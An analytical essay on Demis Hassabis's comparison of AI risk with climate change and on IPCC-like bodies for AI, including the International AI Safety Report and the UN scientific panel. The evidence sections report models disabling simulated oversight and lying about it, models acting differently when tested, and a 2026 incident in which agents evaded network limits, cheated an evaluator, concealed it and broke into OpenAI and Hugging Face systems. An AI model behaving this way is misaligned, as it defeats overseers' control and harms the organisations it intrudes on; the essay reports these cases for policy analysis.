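# Demis Hassabis's call to treat AI risk as seriously as climate change

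## What Hassabis said in October 2023

Demis Hassabis is a co-founder and the chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory. In October 2023, about a week before the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, he told the Guardian that the dangers of AI had to be treated "as seriously as other major global challenges, like climate change". DailyAI's *DeepMind’s CEO draws comparison between AI risks and the climate crisis* (24 October 2023) quotes the remark. Hassabis said that the international community had taken too long to coordinate an effective response to climate change, that people were now living with the consequences, and that "we can't afford the same delay with AI". He proposed starting with "something like the IPCC", the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses published climate research for governments,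 and building further institutions from there.

Hassabis was comparing how seriously the two risks should be taken. In the remarks the press quoted, he put no probability on an AI catastrophe and did not claim that it would do as much damage as climate change. Some of the coverage attributed stronger claims to him. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* described the risks themselves as similar, and Das (2023), in *Google UK’s Head of AI thinks it is an existential threat*, wrote that Hassabis thought generative AI was almost as dangerous as climate change.

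IBTimes UK reported that the dangers he had in mind included the creation of biological weapons and the possible arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. He did not call for AI development to stop, and in the same interview he said AI could be "one of the most important and beneficial technologies ever invented". On 24 October he told an audience in Toronto that the technology was too important for the Silicon Valley habit of "moving fast and breaking things", according to the Public Policy Forum's *Demis Hassabis on AI at ‘a pivotal moment in human history’* (2023).

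### Reports, then research, then perhaps audits

After the IPCC-like body, Hassabis wanted "an equivalent of a Cern for AI safety" that would do research internationally, and then some counterpart of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), "which actually audits these things". His commitment weakened with each proposal. He said "we have to start" with the IPCC-like body, would like to see the research body eventually, and used "maybe" and "one day" when he spoke of the auditing body.

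CERN is the European laboratory for particle physics, near Geneva. Twelve states signed its founding convention in 1953, and 25 now belong. According to CERN's *Our Member States*, members contribute to capital and running costs and sit on the Council, which makes the important decisions. Much of the budget goes on building machines such as the Large Hadron Collider. More than 600 institutes and universities use the facilities, and CERN covers only part of the cost of their experiments. This model is attractive for AI safety because governments share the cost of equipment that few universities could afford alone, and researchers from many countries work on it. Hassabis asked for such an arrangement for AI safety, which differs from governments jointly building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. CERN is also mainly European. The United States is an observer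 and China has a co-operation agreement, so CERN's success is weak evidence that those two would share an AI laboratory.

The IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It calls these checks safeguards. According to the IAEA, Article 3 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude a safeguards agreement with the agency. The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes a yearly cycle in which the agency gathers information about a state and compares it with the state's declarations. The agency chooses measures that could verify the declarations, carries them out in the field and at headquarters, and notes inconsistencies that need following up. It then draws a conclusion about whether the state is meeting its obligations.

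Hassabis wanted an auditing function like the IAEA's, but auditing is the part of the IAEA model that fits AI least well. IAEA inspectors check whether governments keep commitments they have made, whereas private companies build most frontier AI. In the quoted remarks, Hassabis did not specify whom the auditors would visit, which rules they would apply or what right of entry they would have.

### How the IPCC works

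DailyAI wrote of an "independent international regulatory board" similar to the IPCC, and Das of a governing body. The IPCC is neither. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme set it up in 1988, and its members are governments, 195 of them. In its fact sheet *What is the IPCC?*, the IPCC (2024) explains that the governments' representatives meet in plenary sessions to take the major decisions and elect a Bureau that guides the scientific work. A report then goes through these steps, most of which IPCC's *Preparing Reports* sets out:

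1. **Scoping.** Nominated experts draft an outline. The member governments decide whether the work should go ahead, and agree its scope, schedule and budget.
2. **Choosing authors.** Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the Bureau of the relevant working group selects from them, looking for a spread of regions, disciplines and views. For the Sixth Assessment Report, which the panel completed in March 2023, it chose 743 people from about 2,827 nominations, as the IPCC (2024) records in its fact sheet on authors. They volunteer their time, and the IPCC does not pay them.
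3. **First draft.** The authors assess the published literature. They give priority to peer-reviewed work but may use government and industry reports if they check the quality. Outside experts, who put themselves forward, comment on the draft.
4. **Second draft.** The authors revise the report and write a first version of its Summary for Policymakers. Experts and governments comment on both at the same time.
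5. **Final draft.** Governments send a last round of written comments on the summary.
6. **Endorsement.** Government delegates go through the summary line by line, with the scientists in the room, until they agree on it. They then accept the full report as a whole, without debating its text.

The IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 review comments on the Sixth Assessment Report, fewer than 14,000 of them from the final government round. Authors must answer every comment on the first and second drafts in writing, and the panel publishes the comments and answers with the finished report.

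Outsiders find line-by-line approval the strangest step, since it lets diplomats edit a scientific summary. The authors take part in the session to make sure that changes stay consistent with the underlying report (IPCC fact sheet on approval, 2024). Because the governments have all agreed to the text, it is awkward for any of them to dispute the science when they negotiate over climate policy.

Two limits on the IPCC's role matter as much to the analogy as anything on the list. The panel conducts no research of its own, and its assessments are meant to be "policy-relevant but not policy prescriptive". They may lay out scenarios and discuss the implications of different responses, but they do not tell governments which one to choose. The panel also cannot stop a member from leaving. When the United States announced in January 2026 that it was withdrawing, the IPCC replied that participation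 was voluntary and remained open to every member of the UN or the WMO.

The IPCC had been at work for 35 years when Hassabis spoke, so the slow climate response he wanted the world not to repeat happened with the panel in place. A similar panel for AI could not be expected to prevent delay by itself. His plan therefore depends heavily on its later stages, about which he was most tentative.

### The extinction statement and the Bletchley summit

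Hassabis had already endorsed a starker comparison in May 2023, when he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The one-sentence statement holds that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks". It gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples of those risks but does not mention climate change. Other signatories include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and one professor of climate science, Alan Robock of Rutgers University. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was among the prominent researchers who rejected such warnings.

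The extinction statement proposes no institution. By comparing AI risk to climate change instead, Hassabis could draw on a familiar story about delay and a scientific panel to copy. Both were timely, because the summit was due on 1 and 2 November. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, set out his aims for it at the Royal Society on 26 October. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) quoted the extinction statement, added that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk yet, and said that countries lacked a shared understanding of the risks. He too was inspired by the IPCC. He said he would propose a "truly global expert panel", nominated by the countries and organisations at the summit, to publish a report on the state of AI science. That proposal led to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs.

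Sunak also announced a British AI Safety Institute to test new models, saying that only their developers were then testing them, and declined to "rush to regulate". Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced a $10 million fund for research on testing advanced models, which Hassabis welcomed, as Das reported. In its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), Google DeepMind called for more developers to join the safety commitments that it and other labs had made with the US government that July.

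### Whose idea it was

The idea of an "IPCC for AI" was at least five years old by October 2023. Miailhe (2018) recounted in *AI & Global Governance* that President Emmanuel Macron of France proposed one in March 2018, and that Canada and France announced plans for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence that December. Miailhe supported the plan but acknowledged weaknesses in the IPCC, which critics had faulted for imprecise statements of certainty and insensitivity to political and cultural context. He also thought an AI panel would need to be careful with literature outside the journals, which included both serious reports and fear-mongering.

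The new panel's mandate, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, was looser than the IPCC's. The panel was to write assessments but also to "support and guide the responsible adoption of AI", and its values included economic growth. It became the Global Partnership on AI, with 14 countries and the European Union as founding members. Science|Business reported that Bengio co-chaired one of its working groups. The Swiss think tank foraus (2019) again proposed the IPCC as a governance model. In May 2023, *Create an IPCC-like body to harness benefits and combat harms* (Bak-Coleman, Mickens and Tufekci, 2023) called for an intergovernmental panel on digital technology in general, partly to show where companies disclose too little. The continued calls for such a body suggest that the partnership had not filled the role.

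The paper closest to Hassabis was *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published in July 2023. Three of its eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind, and the rest included Bengio and Miles Brundage of OpenAI. It describes four possible institutions and the problems that could make each one fail. A summary on the OECD's AI policy website, *DeepMind: Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, mentioned "repeated calls to create an IPCC, CERN or IAEA equivalent for AI", so the three models Hassabis listed in October were already common proposals three months earlier.

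A Commission on Frontier AI would be the IPCC's counterpart, where experts would seek agreement on AI's opportunities and risks, but it would have little evidence to work from. Ho and colleagues note that 234 scientists from 66 states drew on 14,000 papers for a recent IPCC assessment. There is no comparable body of research on the risks of advanced AI. If governments nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, there would also be no settled science to help them resist political pressure. A commission with broad political representation might fail to reach consensus, and Ho and colleagues suggest that less formal advisory panels might keep up better with the technology.

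An *Advanced AI Governance Organization* would set safety standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. The precedents are the IAEA, the civil aviation agency ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force, which combats money laundering. International standard-setting is slow, while a frontier model can be outdated within a year. States would need a reason to join, and some would worry that rivals were cheating or that inspectors would steal secrets. The paper's suggested incentives include access to AI technology or computing power for members, and import restrictions on AI from countries without certification.

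A *Frontier AI Collaborative*, similar to the vaccine alliance Gavi, would bring advanced AI to countries that cannot build it. General-purpose models can also be used for harm, so wide access could spread dangerous capabilities. Those countries would also need education and infrastructure to use the systems.

An *AI Safety Project*, modeled on CERN and the fusion project ITER, would give leading researchers computing power, engineers and access to the developers' models. Companies may not want to grant that access, because a participant could copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The project might also draw safety researchers away from the labs developing the risky systems.

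Hassabis's plan corresponds to the Commission, the Safety Project and the monitoring role of the Governance Organization, but it has no equivalent of the Collaborative, the institution most concerned with who benefits. He also adds a firm sequence. Ho and colleagues call expert consensus a possible "promising first step", but they do not put the four institutions in order or claim that their grouping is the best one.

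Others in the industry wanted to stop at the scientific panel, at least for now. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and by then ran the start-up Inflection AI, made this case with Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt on 19 October, days before the Hassabis interview. They argued in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023) that lawmakers did not yet understand what they were being urged to regulate. They said a panel that did no primary research and proposed no policies would avoid the conflicts of interest that come with a more active role, and would give companies a trusted body to report to.

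On 27 October the two of them, with Amodei and four others, published the design. Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, gave seven principles:

- Experts from around the world take part, so that governments and firms everywhere can trust the research.
- Scientists lead the work, free of commercial bias.
- The panel deals with safety and security and leaves other AI questions to other forums.
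- It protects corporate intellectual property, so that companies will share information in detail.
- It acquires no regulatory or policymaking authority.
- It helps develop internationally recognised benchmarks for tracking AI progress.
- Its funding is stable enough to keep its analysis independent.

The proposed panel resembles the IPCC less than its name implies. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted computer scientists to run it instead of "political appointees or diplomats", whereas government delegates approve every line of the IPCC's summary. The panel would also go beyond reviewing published literature by producing benchmarks and collecting unpublished information from companies. Both changes respond to a difference between the fields, since a few firms hold much of the important evidence about AI. They also make the panel depend on the goodwill of those firms, two of which Suleyman and Amodei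 were running at the time. The proposal left long-term funding, international buy-in and protection from politicisation for further discussion.

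## Does AI risk deserve the seriousness given to climate change?

All of these plans assumed that AI risk was serious enough to justify new international institutions. Hassabis supported that assumption by comparing AI with climate change. Taking AI risk "as seriously as" climate change can mean at least three things.

Treating AI risk as seriously as climate change could mean that the two carry equal expected harm, which is the damage each might do weighted by its likelihood. Hassabis gave neither a probability nor an estimate of damage, so his words do not support this reading. It could also mean that the two are equally urgent. Geoffrey Hinton went further in May 2023, saying that AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change, though he did not want to devalue the climate threat (Fortune, 2023). Or it could mean that governments should put as much effort into coordinating on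 AI as on the climate. Chatonsky (2026) argues along these lines in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* Over forty years, the climate response has grown to include the IPCC, the Paris Agreement, hundreds of billions of dollars of spending and, in Australia, compulsory disclosures by listed companies. Chatonsky thinks this response is inadequate, but enormous compared with the response to AI.

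Hassabis's words best fit the last meaning, equal effort. He complained that countries took too long to coordinate on climate change, and he asked for coordination on AI. He wanted it to start promptly, but he did not say that AI would do damage sooner than warming would. Equal effort is also the easiest of the three claims to defend. Governments could reasonably work as hard on a less likely danger if preparing for it took a long time, or if they had so far done very little about it.

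### The argument in steps

Hassabis gave his reasons in a few sentences to a newspaper. Spelled out, they come to something like this:

1. AI could cause harm on a global scale.
2. No country can manage that danger alone.
3. Delay in coordinating made climate change worse.
4. Delay would make the dangers of AI worse too.
5. Countries should therefore start coordinating before the danger is plain.

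A week later, Hassabis told CNBC that he did not want to be discussing regulation "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening" (NBC Chicago, *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*).

The law firm Foley, commenting on his remarks, disputed the first step of his argument. It called climate change a clear and present danger, whereas superintelligent AI was very expensive and, "at least at this point", only hypothetical. That was a fair description in 2023, but three years later there is more evidence to consider.

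### Evidence on the dangers since 2023

Hassabis mentioned biological weapons and AGI. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) reviews research on both from before December 2025.

On biology, it describes AI systems with a good command of practical laboratory knowledge. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Researchers test whether such knowledge would help an attacker by running "uplift studies", which compare people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet. Laws and treaties limit what they can test, so participants often carry out a harmless procedure that resembles the dangerous one. Early studies found little or no effect. A more recent one found that models without the relevant safeguards helped substantially with stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon.

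Several developers added safeguards to their 2025 models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices. They included Hassabis's company, where Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was the first model to trigger an internal early warning for chemical and biological risk. Safeguards are rarer in specialised tools for designing proteins and other biological molecules. One survey of 375 such tools found that only 3% had any.

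These findings make biological misuse a more credible danger than it was in 2023, but the probability of an attack is still unknown. An attacker would still need equipment, regulated materials and skill at difficult procedures, and Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about how much these barriers still matter.

The February report was more cautious about loss of control, which it defined as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. A system would need the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. In laboratory tests, models disabled simulated oversight after researchers told them to reach a goal "at all costs", then made false statements about it. But agents still failed at long tasks, and Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems could not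 cause a loss of control. Some experts thought human extinction was a plausible outcome from later systems. Others expected that AI would never become capable enough, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Between May and July 2026, AI agents did in real computer systems some of what researchers had previously seen only in laboratories. OpenAI was training and testing the agents on cybersecurity tasks. They got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed the individual steps. This account comes from *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief published in September 2026 by the UN's new Independent International Scientific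 Panel on AI. The panel used disclosures by both companies and an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR.

Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel and chairs the safety report, said that the three conditions for loss of control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said the immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. It concluded that stopping these agents did not guarantee that humans could control more capable ones.

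The panel did not predict a severe loss of control or estimate how likely one is or when it might happen, but it refused to treat this uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will remain controllable. It reviewed safety practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might adapt, but made no recommendations.

How much the incident proves is open to dispute. People stopped the agents, so it was not a loss of control as the February report defined the term. Hugging Face disclosed little damage. According to Scientific American, the intruder reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and the company found no sign of changes to its public models. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) rejects the panel's interpretation altogether, arguing that the system "did exactly what it was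 built to do". On this view, a developer should expect harmful shortcuts if it gives agents a fixed goal, takes away the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces few norms.

That explanation of the cause may well be right, but it is not very reassuring. A developer with strong commercial reasons to prevent such a break-in failed to do so, and other developers will make ordinary mistakes with more capable agents. The incident therefore supports the claim that AI could cause serious harm across organisations, but it does not show that the harm would be global.

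### What can and cannot be measured

Climate scientists can measure the cause of warming in tonnes of carbon dioxide and the result in degrees. They agree that human activity is responsible, and disagree mainly about how fast the warming will go and what it will do. AI researchers have no comparable units and rely on test scores. Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap", because performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and may behave differently, a problem climate scientists don't face when they measure the atmosphere.

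The disagreement among AI experts is also more fundamental, since they dispute whether the worst outcomes are possible at all. Nobody can currently show whether AI carries as much expected harm as climate change, so a case for equal effort can't depend on that comparison.

### Whether countries need one another

*The Tragedy of Productivity (2025)* argues that AI is harder to coordinate than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons were, partly because many independent companies, universities, states and open-source communities develop it, and none of them can coordinate the rest. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation (2024)* argues that if dangerous capabilities spread widely, AI will resemble climate change more than the nuclear bomb, with many self-interested decisions adding up to a risk that nobody chose.

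The United States and China, however, hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI systems, according to the UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026, covered in The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns…* (2026). The United States alone holds about three-quarters. The same two countries are the largest emitters of carbon dioxide, but they produce less than half of the world's total. An agreement between them could thus cover far more of frontier AI than of the climate problem, if the two rivals were willing to make one. Hassabis seems to have seen the need for cooperation. When CNBC asked about working with China, he said "we have to talk to everyone at this stage".

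Other countries matter more once the models spread. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. The UN panel adds that AI failures can cross borders and that no single country or organisation sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. A country could still do a good deal by testing models or making developers liable for damage, but it cannot control models built elsewhere on its own. The second step of the argument therefore holds in that narrower form.

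### What delay did to the climate

The history of climate policy is more complicated than Hassabis's remark suggests. The figures below are rounded world totals of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry.

| Year | Event | Emissions that year (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Two UN agencies set up the IPCC | about 22 |
| 1992 | Governments adopt the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change | 22–23 |
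| 1997 | Governments adopt the Kyoto Protocol | about 24 |
| 2015 | Governments adopt the Paris Agreement | about 35 |
| 2023 | Hassabis compares AI risk with climate change | about 37 |

Delay made climate change worse. Emissions rose by around 60% between the founding of the IPCC and the Paris Agreement. Much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so warming depends on total emissions over time. Each year of high emissions added to that total and meant later cuts had to be steeper.

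Governments set up the scientific panel on climate change fairly quickly and had a treaty four years later. The delays came afterwards, as they argued over who should cut emissions and who should pay. Kyoto set binding targets only for industrialised countries, and the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement, each government picks its own target. Governments could spend decades on the same kind of bargaining after setting up an AI panel, however good its reports are.

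The best defense of Hassabis's position is that climate negotiations would have gone worse without the IPCC. Negotiators are even less likely to agree when they dispute the facts as well as the costs, and there has been progress, though it has been slow. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* points out that solar power is now cheaper than coal, that major car makers have announced an end to combustion engines, and that demand for fossil fuels is nearing a permanent decline. It is hard to say how much credit the IPCC deserves for this, since subsidies and mass production also did a great deal to make solar panels cheap. This defense suggests that a scientific panel is useful, perhaps necessary, but far from sufficient.

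*The AI Risk Spectrum (2025)* cites a faster precedent, the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It credits the treaty's success to clear scientific agreement, identifiable substitutes for the chemicals, and financial help that made joining attractive to developing countries. Governments could offer similar financial help for AI, but the other two conditions are missing, and the lack of a substitute may be the bigger obstacle. The South China Morning Post quoted Hinton making a similar point about climate change, where the remedy is easy to state: "you just stop burning carbon". Researchers have no comparably simple instruction for making powerful AI safe. An AI panel would have to help find the remedy as well as describe the problem, which is a reason to take Hassabis's proposed research body more seriously than his panel.

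### Whether delay would work the same way with AI

AI has no close equivalent of carbon dioxide building up in the air, so if delay is dangerous, the main reason is the speed of AI progress. The UN panel's preliminary report found that the length of task AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, according to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'*. At that rate, it would double at least six times in the four years between the founding of the IPCC and the climate convention, which was the quick part of climate diplomacy. *AI Risk Skepticism (2021)* suggests that AI may leave less time to correct mistakes than warming, which raises temperatures by a few degrees over a century. Some steps, above all the release of open weights, are also hard to reverse. UN News (2026) reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told governments "do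 not wait" at the launch of the preliminary report.

There is more reason to wait with AI, though, than there was with climate change by the 1990s, when scientists already knew what caused warming and what would slow it. Another year may reveal which AI dangers are real and which safeguards work. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not help, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Foley observed that nobody sounded a warning when the Industrial Revolution brought in coal. The warnings about AI have come much earlier in the technology's development, which gives governments a better chance to prepare but less evidence to guide them.

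The dilemma is sharpest for binding rules. It hardly applies to sharing incident reports or setting up a scientific panel, because these cost little and governments can change them if they work badly. The argument for acting before the danger is clear therefore supports Hassabis's first proposal well, but it needs more evidence to justify an auditor with real powers.

### Who profits, and LeCun's accusation

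Fossil fuel companies profited from the fuels that cause climate change, and some of them spent years casting doubt on the science. AI companies also profit from the technology that creates the risk, but their leaders have given some of the most prominent warnings about it. These warnings may deserve extra weight because they go against the leaders' own interests, or they may be an attempt to shape the rules in their favor.

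Meta's Yann LeCun took the second view. On 29 October 2023, five days after the Guardian interview appeared, he wrote on X that Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were "doing massive corporate lobbying". He predicted that if their "fearmongering campaigns" succeeded, open-source AI would be "regulated out of existence" and a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control AI. LeCun also said that people could build AI systems that were safe and under control, and that he had made concrete proposals for doing so. He was attacking the lobbying in general, and the CNBC report on the dispute does not connect his post with the climate comparison.

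Hassabis told CNBC on that Tuesday that he disagreed with most of this and that DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them. He then described three kinds of risk. The first is near-term harms, including misinformation, deepfakes and bias. The second is misuse by bad actors, which depends on who can get access to powerful systems. The third is the longer-term risk from AGI itself, which raises the questions of whether people can control it, what values and goals to give it, and how to make sure it keeps to them.

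The list shows that he was worried about more than extinction, but it does not rebut LeCun's charge, which was about who would gain from the rules. A company can describe a danger accurately while lobbying for rules that hurt its competitors. LeCun had a stake too, since Meta was giving away its LLaMA models and stood to lose from limits on open release. The evidence from 2026 is a better guide to whether the danger is real than either man's motives, though it depends heavily on what companies choose to test and disclose.

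### Present harms and the view from climate research

Hassabis's list does bear on another objection, that talk of distant catastrophes draws attention away from damage AI is already doing. Tucker and colleagues make a version of this objection to the UN brief, arguing that the panel treated corporate misbehaviour as a technical mystery and put abstract fears of lost control ahead of legal liability, a tested way of making companies pay for harm. Liability would give governments grounds to act without settling whether AI could wipe anyone out. The panel did discuss liability, but noted that it is difficult to prove causation, define reasonable care and cover losses too large for one firm.

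There is some evidence that frontier risks are crowding out older concerns. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on frontier risks. It was meant to complement broader work, including that of the UN panel, whose preliminary report covers human rights, democracy and child safety. The panel's other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, calls the spread of lies online an "information Armageddon", UN News reported. The older subjects have hardly been neglected, since they gained a place in the UN report after losing one in the safety report. The Hugging Face break-in is both a present harm, as a security failure with an identifiable victim, and a warning about later systems.

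Several writers on climate have treated AI as a related problem, even though it competes with warming for political attention. Bill McKibben, who wrote one of the first popular books on global warming, ranked AI with warming and genetic engineering as threats humanity has created for itself (Scientific American, *Environmental Thinker Bill McKibben Sounds Warning on Technology*). An article in Resources draws four lessons for AI from energy and climate policy. *Climate Research Agendas Should Account for Anticipated AI Risks*, a preprint addressed to climate professionals, goes furthest. It argues that the risks from AI may arrive sooner than many effects of climate change, and asks whether the field should therefore shift its balance between near-term and long-term research.

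## The IPCC model and the two AI panels

Governments have set up two versions of the first of Hassabis's three institutions, a scientific panel. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley summit, and the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Whether either counts as an IPCC for AI depends on which features of the IPCC matter.

A new panel might copy five features of the IPCC: government membership, assessment of existing evidence, broad authorship, no policy recommendations, and government approval of the summary. A well-run committee of scientists could assess the evidence, recruit a broad group of authors and avoid policy recommendations on its own. The other two features, government membership and approval, tie governments to the findings, and neither AI panel has them.

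### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley asked for this report in November 2023, and an interim version came out in May 2024, shortly before the next summit, in Seoul. The first full edition followed in January 2025, with contributions from 100 experts across 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations, according to *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025).

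The writers revised the report within a year, issuing a short "Key Update" in October 2025 on new capabilities and their risks, and another in November on safeguards. In the November update, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, counted at least 12 companies with published safety frameworks, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, in time for a summit in India.

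Britain is the main sponsor. Its government commissioned the report, and the UK AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, also supplies staff.

A team of more than 30 people writes the text. Specialists comment on early drafts, and a combined draft then goes to several groups of reviewers. One group is made up of senior advisers, including Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Civil society organisations also comment, as do companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The writers use the comments "where appropriate", according to Bengio and colleagues, whereas IPCC authors must reply to every reviewer in writing.

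Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reports that 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated one representative for that edition. The representatives gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content. A government's nominee can therefore object to a sentence but, unlike a delegate at the IPCC's line-by-line approval, cannot block it.

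Under this arrangement, a country that backs the Safety Report nominates an adviser and lends its name to the project. Its backing does not mean that it accepts the findings, as a disclaimer in the report makes explicit.

The United States declined to give the 2026 edition even this much support, as Bengio confirmed when it came out. American officials had commented on earlier drafts, and the 2025 edition had carried the name of the US Department of Commerce. The November update counted 30 countries on the advisory panel. The February list has 29, including China but not the United States. It is unclear whether Washington objected to the content or was pulling back from international agreements, as it did that January when it left the Paris Agreement and the World Health Organization. The report did not need American support to be completed, but it lost the backing of the government with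 the most power over frontier developers.

### The UN scientific panel

The UN panel originated separately, with a temporary High-Level Advisory Body on AI that Secretary-General Guterres convened in 2023. The body's final report the next year recommended a scientific panel and a global forum on AI governance. UN member states agreed to both in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, then spent most of a year negotiating the details.

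The hardest question was how much control governments should have over the panel. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, recalls that developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke says the negotiators settled for a vague resolution because they could not agree on detailed working rules.

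The General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has these features:

- Forty experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff are ineligible.
- Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest when they are nominated, and members must keep their disclosures up to date.
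- The members elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.
- They produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, based on existing research, and may add shorter briefs on particular themes.
- Military AI is outside their remit.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies. Guterres then recommended 19 women and 21 men, whom the General Assembly had to appoint.

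The United States had let the resolution pass in August, though at the same meeting it demanded a vote on an unrelated text and cast the only vote against it. But in February 2026 it demanded a vote on the panel's members. Its representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly appointed all 40 members on 12 February by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay sided with the United States, and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, the Inquirer reported. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said helped run a leading state-owned bank. Two of the panel's members are American.

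The members held their first meeting on 3 March and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, of Canada and the Philippines, as co-chairs. They published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists its seven domains:

1. AI science, advances and trajectories
2. Uses in society, including science, health, education and agriculture
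3. Economic implications
4. Security, systems and the environment
5. Human rights, information and democracy
6. Cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
7. Management, governance and reliability

The report was timed for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The same resolution created this yearly forum, where governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss AI for up to two days. It cannot regulate anything, and its main link to the panel is the annual report, which panel members present there. Governments therefore respond to a finished text. The next report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

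In an early critique, *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) compares the report's definition of AI with older official ones. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The OECD dropped both phrases in 2023, and the EU's AI Act restored only the reference to design. The UN panel's definition has neither phrase and does not mention objectives. It describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and that learn from experience. Salvaggio argues that this wording hides the people who build AI, and that governments will carry the omission into their policies.

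That is a fair criticism of the definition but too harsh on the report as a whole. Elsewhere the panel's members write that private firms decide on training data, safeguards and release, and Salvaggio quotes a passage in which they blame harm mainly on design and deployment decisions. Still, lawmakers borrow definitions, so this one deserved more scrutiny. The UN panel had three months to work and left its wider consultation until after publication.

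### How closely they resemble the IPCC

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' role | 195 governments are members | 29 governments each nominated an adviser | The General Assembly appointed the experts |
| Authors | 743 for the last full assessment | More than 30 writers, with over 100 experts contributing | 40 members |
| Basis | Existing evidence | Existing evidence | Existing evidence |
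| Final say on the summary | Governments, line by line | The writers | The members |
| Policy recommendations | No | No | No |
| Full reports | Every six to seven years | About once a year | Once a year |
| United States in 2026 | Announced its withdrawal | Declined to back the report | Voted against the appointments |

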